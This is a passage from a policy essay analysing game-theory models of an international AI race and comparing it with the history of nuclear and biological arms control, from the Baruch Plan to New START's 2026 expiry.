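The payoffs matter as much as the number of rivals. If a mutual race is worth only 0.5 instead of 2, because governments have come to fear it more, a state needs only a 33% chance that the others will hold back for restraint to be its best choice. If racing against restrained rivals is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is best whatever the others do, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) applies this reasoning to two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how bad the consequences of racing must be before pausing serves a state's own interest.

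### Punishing cheats

Players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose the payoffs are those in the table, and one side can cheat for k rounds before the other discovers it, after which both race forever. Each side values a payoff in one round at δ times the same payoff a round earlier. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient government.

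A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round. A state that cheats gets 5 for the k rounds before the other side discovers it, and 1 in every round after that. Over all rounds, with a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.5. The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.50 if discovery takes one round, about 0.79 if it takes three, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve.

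Slow detection therefore undermines cooperation in the same way that impatience does. Leaders may be impatient if they expect to lose office soon or think the relationship will not last. Better verification can make up for some of this by shortening k, but it can't help if a cheat wins outright before anyone notices, because no later rounds remain in which to punish it. If punishment lasted forever, one false alarm would end cooperation permanently, so a real treaty would need some way to settle accusations.

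*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the same idea more realistically. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace that they don't control. A slower pace of development is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, the danger is greater or the firms are more patient. But even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, a permanent race can be an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to race, faster safety research alone will not change that expectation.

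*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when to release a system rather than how fast to build it. It assumes that more research time makes a system safer, but with diminishing returns. If so, the first months of a delay add the most safety per month, and rivals who would never accept a long pause might still benefit considerably from a short one.

### The Manhattan Trap

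In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the trust dilemma to superintelligence. They answer people who want the United States to race for it in a modern Manhattan Project. They accept two of their opponents' assumptions and try to show that these lead to the opposite conclusion.

Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. A rival that saw such an advantage coming would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI could overpower every army only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and such fast growth would also make it hardest to control. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have as much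 power over their own country as over foreign ones, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive.

One paper concludes that each government would rather nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. In its payoff table, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice whenever the rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back, so it could make sense even if verification were far from perfect.

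But an example in the same paper points the other way. Suppose the United States is 90% sure that it could control a superintelligence, and believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Racing then carries a 10% risk of ruin and holding back a 20% risk, so a government that cares about survival races. On these figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too, which is far above the earlier figure of 11%.

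The gap arises because racing is much worse in the payoff table than in the example. In the table, a state that races unopposed gets only a fifth of what it gets from mutual restraint. If a safe victory is worth as much as mutual restraint and a catastrophe is worth nothing, that implies an 80% chance of catastrophe. In the example, the chance is 10%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and say that their argument holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. Their basic claim that the game is a trust dilemma does hold in that case, but each side then needs a lot of trust, and verification has to be very good.

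Whether the race is a trust dilemma also depends on how much winning is worth. Suppose a safe victory is worth W times as much as mutual restraint, and racing unopposed leads to catastrophe with probability d. The race is a trust dilemma only if (1 − d) × W is less than 1. If victory is worth no more than mutual restraint, any risk of catastrophe makes it a trust dilemma. If victory is worth twice as much, the risk must exceed 50%, and if it is worth three times as much, about 67%. Someone who thinks that winning would secure freedom for centuries, and that engineers can probably keep control, is in a prisoner's dilemma by this test and has no reason to be persuaded by the argument.

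Quick detection makes cheating on an agreement less attractive because it shortens the cheat's head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes this factor in a model of whether states keep an agreement. If inspectors catch a violation at once, the first side to break the deal might have only about a 50% chance of winning the race that follows, but with a long head start its chance could be much higher. Suppose that victory is worth twice as much as the agreement, losing is worth nothing and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. With a 50% chance of winning, cheating has an expected value of 0.9, which is less than the 1 a state gets by keeping the deal. With an 80% chance, the expected value is 1.44. If victory is worth three times as much as the agreement, a state does better by cheating even when inspectors catch it immediately.

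The assumptions that Katzke and Futerman borrow are also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and argue that China does not yet appear determined to race for it. They find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, though they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The danger to democracy may not deter decision-makers either, because some of them, such as a president who expects to control the system, might see the new power as a benefit.

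*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion, that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. Since safety work slows the growth of capability, every country cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so safety work can only lower a country's security, and the country would cut it even if ψ were zero. Mutual restraint would appeal to both sides on this measure only if ψ were above 1, meaning that a rival's progress reduces a country's security more than equal progress of its own increases it. The paper leaves out catastrophe on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while a loss of control lies in the future. Some officials may well think that way, but the formula can't show whether they do.

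### Sharing discoveries to end a race

Stafford and Trager consider a different kind of bargain in a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes while checking that they don't build bombs. In the AI version, the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees to stay out of the race.

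In the model, two states each decide in every period whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Every discovery has everyday benefits, which are larger for a state that has the discovery to itself. Any discovery might also be the breakthrough to "transformative AI", which ends the race, gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm.

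Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the terms, the race resumes. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

Paying the laggard to leave the race sometimes fails where sharing knowledge with it works. If the leader paid in cash, its lead would grow until the laggard was too far behind to be a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

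Whether the leader and the laggard agree depends on the size of the gap between them. When the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up, with or without a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. When the benefits are larger, the laggard keeps going however far behind it is, and the leader will share only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. In one example of what they call the Goldilocks effect, the two sides agree only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard thinks its chances are good enough to race. At three or more, the leader doesn't feel threatened enough to share.

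High stakes can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing in the same example from 4 to 1, no gap between the leader and the laggard allows a deal. The laggard would now willingly give up its chance at the breakthrough, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it refuses to share anything. They also find that some deals still hold when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or when the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. In the second case, a run of bad luck can look like cheating, because a leader that has found nothing new may have nothing left to share.

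This deal has serious problems as a plan for the United States and China. It never slows the leader down, so it does nothing to prevent the leader from making a dangerous breakthrough. It would also require China to accept permanent second place and the United States to loosen its export controls. If the lead in models is only months, as Abiri's figures suggest, the laggard may be too close to give up.

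The bargain looks more promising for countries that want the benefits of AI but have little hope of building the best systems. Each country that accepted would reduce the number of racers by one. But the model has only two players, so it does not show how a leader would deal with several laggards at once, or what would stop one laggard from passing the shared discoveries to another.

### Which game fits AI for science

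Most of these models assume a race that ends when one side reaches the goal, but AI for science has hundreds of smaller goals. A better fusion simulation, a new crop variety and a useful RNA structure are all worth having even if another country gets them first, and none of them ends the competition. Katzke and Futerman say that gradual progress would let other states keep up and would give nobody a decisive advantage. They also distinguish a race for superintelligence from the broader American aim of staying ahead in technology, which is closer to the Genesis Mission's purpose. Their trust dilemma therefore doesn't describe most AI for science.

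The same features make any agreement to stop research very unlikely. In Stafford and Trager's model, when the everyday benefits of AI are high enough compared with the expected harm from accidents, the two states cannot reach a deal whatever the gap between them, and both keep researching. Drug design and materials discovery fit that condition rather well. But the model leaves out spending on safety, and an agreement about precautions would not require anyone to stop. A state could keep looking for new gene therapies and still check who is using its AI models for virology.

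Low decisiveness should make corner-cutting less tempting, because in most scientific fields a laboratory that skips a safety review gains a little time in a search that depends heavily on luck. But accidents can happen before anyone wins. In a version of their model where the danger depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of being careful and gets only part of the benefit. In biology, every laboratory that handles pathogens adds to the risk, including those that will never lead the field.

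Some shared precautions in science seem best described as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two countries can take a precaution that reduces its research by 3 units but prevents 2 units of expected harm at home and 2 in the other country. Neither would adopt it alone, since it would lose 1 unit overall, but if both adopt it, each gains 1. If the precaution prevented 4 units of harm at home, each country would gain by adopting it even without a treaty, so failure to adopt it would be a domestic problem.

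To add rivalry to this example, suppose each government subtracts from its own payoff a fraction r of its rival's payoff. If both adopt the precaution, each values the result at 1 − r. If only one adopts it, the cheat values the result at 2 + r, because it saves the cost and gains from its rival's loss. With no rivalry, cooperation requires δᵏ to be at least 0.5, as in the earlier game. When r is 0.5, δᵏ must be at least 0.8. The minimum discount factor therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.80 if each side discovers cheating after one round, and from 0.79 to 0.93 if discovery takes three rounds.

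At r = 1, the agreement is worthless to both governments even though it makes both countries safer, because neither gains an advantage over the other. Below r = 1, cooperation gets gradually harder as rivalry increases, but faster detection can offset much of this. Few governments can be at r = 1 on every issue, because they would then gain nothing from trade that benefits both sides equally. A government's r may be close to 1 in a field with obvious military uses and close to 0 in weather forecasting, so a single figure for American or Chinese rivalry would be misleading.

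Different rungs of the ladder of safety regimes also involve different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in strategic situations, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a trust dilemma, and the setting of standards as a coordination problem, in which everyone mainly wants to do what the others do. This is a classification, not a finding about governments, but it is plausible for the lower rungs. Two countries that want to report AI incidents to each other need common categories, and neither gains much by secretly using different ones.

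AI that speeds up AI research comes closest to having a finish line. If each advance makes the next one quicker, a small lead could grow into a large one, and there may never be a later round in which a state might punish cheating. Current projects in fusion or RNA do not have this property, but they run on the same computers as AI research and often use the same models. A negotiator who wanted to limit one without limiting the other would have to tell them apart, and would face the transparency-security trade-off, which is the main reason arms control treaties are rare in Coe and Vaynman's model.

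### Where the payoffs come from

All of these results follow from payoffs that the modellers chose. *The Manhattan Trap* and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reach opposite conclusions about the same two countries because the first assumes that racing unopposed is nearly as bad as defeat, while the second leaves out catastrophe. Both are internally reasonable, but neither measured what Xi or Trump would prefer. More elaborate mathematics would not establish how much officials fear the race. A model can show that rivals can sustain an agreement if that fear is strong enough and officials can detect cheating in time, and it can show which changes would help most.

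The models also represent each state as a single actor with stable preferences. This can be a poor approximation, as Congress's refusal to give the Genesis Mission its own office shows. A president, a legislature and a company may each have different payoffs, and a treaty has to hold despite those differences.

Governments' statements give some clues about which game they believe they are in. Sacks complained that Biden never asked whether China would also hold back, which suits a trust dilemma, where a reliable answer might change someone's mind. Trump's wish to preserve American leadership fits a prisoner's dilemma better, because it would not obviously be satisfied if China adopted matching guardrails. Either man may have been speaking for effect. Governments' responses to actual offers of verified limits are a better test, because a government in a trust dilemma should accept limits once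 it can verify them, while one in a single-shot prisoner's dilemma should refuse even with perfect inspection.

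## What the nuclear arms race shows

Washington and Moscow began offering each other limits on nuclear weapons in 1946 and signed their last such treaty in 2010. How they responded to those offers is better evidence of what rivals will accept than the payoffs assumed in a model. The table compares the main cases by how intense the rivalry was, what the parties agreed, what they left unrestricted and whether the agreement lasted. It includes the Biological Weapons Convention, the case closest to a rivalry in science. Any rating of rivalry is a rough judgment influenced by hindsight.

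| Case | Rivalry at the time | Agreed | Left free | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Rising fast | Nothing | Everything | No agreement |
| Hotline, 1963 | High | A direct link between the two capitals | All weapons | Yes |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | High, starting to ease | No tests in the air, in space or under water | Underground tests | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | High | No spread of nuclear weapons to more states | The arsenals of the five nuclear powers | Yes, with a few states outside |
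| SALT I, 1972 | High, easing | A five-year freeze on missile launchers | The number of warheads on each missile | Yes, beyond its term |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | High, easing | Almost no missile defences | Missiles for attack | Until the US left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | High, easing | No biological weapons | Peaceful research on the same germs | In force, but the Soviet Union broke it for years |
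| INF Treaty, 1987 | Easing quickly | No ground-launched missiles of medium range | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | Until 2019 |
| START, 1991 | Low | Deep cuts in long-range weapons | Short-range weapons | Yes, until 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Low at first, high by the end | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Short-range and stored weapons | Expired in 2026 |

### An offer to give up the bomb

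In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to put them under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group doubted that inspections alone could stop a country from building bombs in secret. It wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

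Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, made its terms tougher. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His version also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its uranium reserves and of the state of its research, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

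The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months, when only the United States had any, and each would punish violations under its own laws. On December 31, 1946, ten countries on the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

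A report from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* treats the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. Zaidi and Dafoe are rightly sceptical of that, because with or without a veto, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would have been the threat of war. They think the talks failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Stalin was set on having his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army.

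Growing hostility made agreement harder, but so did American overconfidence. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Other officials expected the American monopoly to last much longer, so they saw little reason to make concessions for a deal. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one, about as Bush and Conant had warned.

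Rivalry also partly explains the earlier American willingness to talk. Secretary of State James Byrnes came to support international control after he noticed that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

### Three inspections or seven

The hotline was much easier to agree on. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link. The link cost very little and did not limit any weapons, and it remained in use after the Soviet Union dissolved.

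A ban on nuclear tests took years longer. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Fallout from one American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and caused alarm around the world. In 1958 experts from both sides meeting in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But an underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that might have been tests.

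The governments haggled over the number of visits for years. The United States usually asked for 20 a year, later for 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. Khrushchev usually offered 3. He withdrew the offer in late 1961, then hinted at 2 or 3 again a year later. By early 1963 the United States wanted 7 and the Soviet Union offered 3. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, and neither came from seismology, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

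Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He had some grounds for suspicion, since President Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev also wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found out how weak the Soviet Union was, which is an example of the transparency-security trade-off.

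The two sides banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963, and the negotiators finished the text ten days later.

However, the United States had already proposed that formula in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it until the summer of 1963. On July 2 he withdrew his offer of inspections and stopped insisting on a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Detection had therefore been good enough to make a treaty possible for about four years before one was signed.

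The Cuban crisis, a conciliatory speech by Kennedy and concern about China help to explain the timing of the treaty. Washington and Moscow agreed in part because each had another rival. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and China worried him most. Khrushchev was quarrelling with Mao Zedong and also feared a West German bomb. The chief American negotiator believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate the Chinese, although Khrushchev ignored American hints about joint action against China's nuclear programme.

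The treaty left the arms race largely intact. America's military chiefs accepted it on condition that testing continued underground, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty did end most fallout from nuclear tests. A US government study tentatively found that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

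The ban has also survived some possible breaches. Underground tests sometimes released radioactive material that drifted across borders, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments avoided criticizing each other publicly over it. The treaty would have collapsed in the simple repeated game, where one accusation ends cooperation forever.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 built on the same shared interest. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it while the United States was fighting a Soviet-supplied army in Vietnam. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. On disarmament, the five nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline. Bandarra (2026, *No Consensus, Again*) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear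 weapons and finds disarmament far more difficult. The rivals were much more willing to restrain other countries than themselves. The equivalent for AI would be a joint effort to keep dangerous biological tools away from terrorists while the race continued.

### What satellites could see in 1972

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two sites for anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles, and the two countries later reduced the limit to one site. Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before the summit, but the Soviet leadership let it go ahead.

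In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, one limiting missile defenses and the other limiting offensive missile launchers. These agreements are hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals will accept hotlines but not limits on what they can build. They are better evidence than the START treaty, which the two countries signed after their rivalry had eased, less than five months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Neither 1972 agreement required inspectors. Each country monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

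SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. The number of American long-range warheads therefore roughly doubled during the 1970s. A limit on warheads would have been hard to check because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside them. The United States was also ahead and did not want to stop, while the Soviet Union did not want to give up the chance to catch up. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about where multiple warheads would lead.

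*Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on AI, concedes that the SALT agreements did little to shrink nuclear arsenals but says they helped make possible later treaties that did. That is plausible, because negotiators learned how to define and count weapons. But the later treaties also needed a different Soviet leader, so the fact that they followed SALT is weak evidence that SALT led to them.

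The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory can legally grow the same bacteria to make a vaccine, so whether the work violates the convention depends on its purpose. The convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

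The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

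The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty, by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, and after years of argument Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. The Soviet Union had signed the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention in the same year, with the same rival, so hostility cannot explain why the first violation stayed small and the second became enormous. Ease of detection is a better explanation, because satellites can spot a large radar, but a biological weapons plant can look identical to a vaccine plant.

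The comparison is imperfect. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, so it gave up less by joining the convention than it would have by limiting missiles. Some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped, and no inspector could have reassured them.

Inspections in biology also faced obstacles other than rivalry. In 2001, when relations with Russia were fairly good, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and work on biological defence. Inspecting dual-use AI models that design proteins raises a similar difficulty.

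### When inspectors were finally allowed in

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, largely because officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought instruments to Nevada and measured an American nuclear explosion, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Neither government gave up any weapons for this Joint Verification Experiment, but it helped them agree on new verification procedures in 1990, and the treaty came into force that year. The experiment is the closest nuclear parallel to shared testing methods, the middle rung of the ladder of safety regimes.

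The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, on intermediate-range nuclear forces, in December 1987. Under it, they destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories. START followed in 1991. Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* describes it as the two countries' first major attempt to reduce their long-range arsenals.

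Khrushchev refused to accept seven inspection visits a year. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, accepted far more. By then he wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, so it is difficult to tell whether the treaties eased the rivalry or resulted from its easing. The INF talks had begun in 1981, in one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and the Soviet side walked out in 1983. This history gives the moderate claim some renewed support. While still hostile, the rivals accepted limits that satellites could check, but they agreed to cuts that needed inspectors only as the hostility faded.

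### The record in 2026

Some later treaties were less successful than START. START II, signed in 1993, never took effect, and an agreement that entered into force in 2003 had fewer ways to check compliance, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). New START restored serious limits in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections of the other a year.

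New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that Russia promised to stay within the limits for as long as the United States does.

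American officials gave two main reasons for letting the treaty lapse: it did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, and it did not include China. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to an extension. Hostility between the two parties was therefore only part of the problem, because concern about China, which had never signed the treaty, also helped to end it.

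On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level contact between their armed forces, which had been suspended since 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries resumed talking even as the treaty's limits lapsed, which broadly fits the moderate claim.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also under strain. Its review conference ended on May 22, 2026, without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says that Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but that several countries were prepared to this time. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* reports that a dispute between the United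 States and Iran prevented consensus, and that the five nuclear powers resisted new steps on disarmament. The rejected text would have done little more than reaffirm the treaty and earlier decisions, according to Kimball (2026) in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*.

This failure is less serious than the end of New START. A review conference works by consensus, so one government can block a final document, and the treaty's obligations remain in force even without one. But non-nuclear states accepted unequal terms in return for a promise of disarmament, and each failure gives them more reason to doubt that promise.

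Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Their joint declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but sets no date for it. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

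### Three powers instead of two

China has never accepted numerical limits on its nuclear weapons. It has about 600 warheads, against roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to estimates in Mondo's *SAD poziva na novi nuklearni sporazum*. Chinese officials say the United States and Russia should cut first. American officials reply that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. A freeze at today's numbers would keep China permanently behind, and an equal ceiling near the American level would let it build thousands more warheads. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946 and also preferred to catch up.

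Equality is harder to define among three countries than between two. Two countries can both feel safe with the same number of weapons. But if three countries had an equal ceiling of 1,550 warheads, each would have to consider facing 3,100 from the other two combined. If countries A and B each insisted on matching the other two combined, then A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2C, so C could have no weapons. If C made the same demand, none of them could have any. Few officials ask for that much, but a weaker version of this worry appears in American arguments for counting Chinese and Russian weapons together.

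The list of parties also tends to grow. Russia has wanted Britain and France included in any multilateral talks. Both have been reluctant because their arsenals are small, and China makes the same argument. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three peers.

Some smaller steps look feasible. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes that the United States, Russia and China warn each other before they launch certain missiles. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia. China resists new agreements, but it voluntarily notified the United States before its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The paper also cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it fills all its launchers. China might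 therefore agree to New START's old limit of 700, although such a promise could be unstable without verification.

A third power can help or hinder agreement between two others. China's nuclear programme gave Washington and Moscow a reason to cooperate in 1963, but in 2026 its arsenal gave Washington a reason to refuse a deal with Moscow. In 1963 China did not yet have nuclear weapons, and the other two could still hope to prevent it from getting them. The leading AI powers are mainly the United States and China, so in that respect the older cases involving two powers may be the better guide.

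### Why some negotiations succeeded

Crises can help or hurt arms agreements. The Cuban missile crisis is the usual explanation for the agreements of 1963, and it fits the hotline well. But in the spring of 1960, negotiators had only two big questions left on a test ban, the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit and the chance of agreement was lost. A pause in testing that began in 1958 collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Perhaps a crisis helps when it leaves both leaders frightened of the same accident, and does harm when it leaves one of them feeling deceived.

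Parity, or rough equality of strength, seems to matter when countries negotiate over numbers of weapons, and much less when they agree on rules of conduct. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and offered terms that the Soviet Union could not accept. The two countries signed SALT I, which limited missiles, after the Soviet Union had caught up in them, and China still refuses limits while it is behind. But the Soviet Union signed a test ban in 1963 when it was weaker, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal by design.

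Equality between rivals may also matter less for AI than for nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so it can tolerate equality with a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Daley adds that a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may give countries no comparable reason for restraint. If they are right, two countries with equal AI could both still want to race.

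Cost helps to explain the ABM Treaty. Missile defences were expensive, and the other side could overwhelm them by building more missiles. But multiple warheads were a fairly cheap way to add striking power, and both countries kept building them. Gorbachev's need to save money also gave him a reason to limit arms. Yet Stalin paid for a bomb in 1946 even though his country was in ruins, so leaders who feel threatened enough will accept very high costs.

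Ease of detection best distinguishes the cases where arms control succeeded from those where it failed. Governments limited atmospheric tests, missile launchers and defensive radars, all of which they could observe from outside. They did not limit underground tests or multiple warheads, and a ban on biological weapons that nobody could check failed for years. But being able to detect violations does not make a government want an agreement. A 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests and provides for a worldwide monitoring network has still not come into force because the United States, China and several other states have not ratified it.

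Leaders clearly influenced the timing of agreements. Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other in secret before the Moscow talks, and Gorbachev dropped the decades-old Soviet objection to inspectors. People can easily exaggerate this influence in hindsight, because they judge leaders as far-sighted or stubborn by whether they signed a treaty. Truman chose Baruch partly to please Congress and soon regretted it, yet Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have led to international control.

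### Did the treaties limit only what nobody wanted?

Sceptics argue that arms control works only where it is unnecessary. They say the superpowers banned tests that they could move underground, gave up missile defences that did not work, and froze launchers because they preferred to add warheads. The suggestion that China could accept a limit of 700 launchers because it does not plan to build more fits this pattern.

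The sceptics are right about much of the record, but not about the test ban or the INF Treaty. In April 1963 America's military chiefs still wanted to test "in all environments", and both the United States and the Soviet Union had recently done so on a huge scale. Under the INF Treaty, both countries destroyed modern missiles that they had paid for and deployed. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences the treaty prohibited, so by then at least the treaty was constraining it.

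Talking about what a country "wants" can also be misleading. If a treaty reassures both sides in a trust dilemma, neither builds the weapon, and an observer may conclude that neither ever wanted it. The treaty would still have been important, because both would have built the weapon without it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* makes the related argument that good agreements provide predictability and help countries avoid expensive build-ups.

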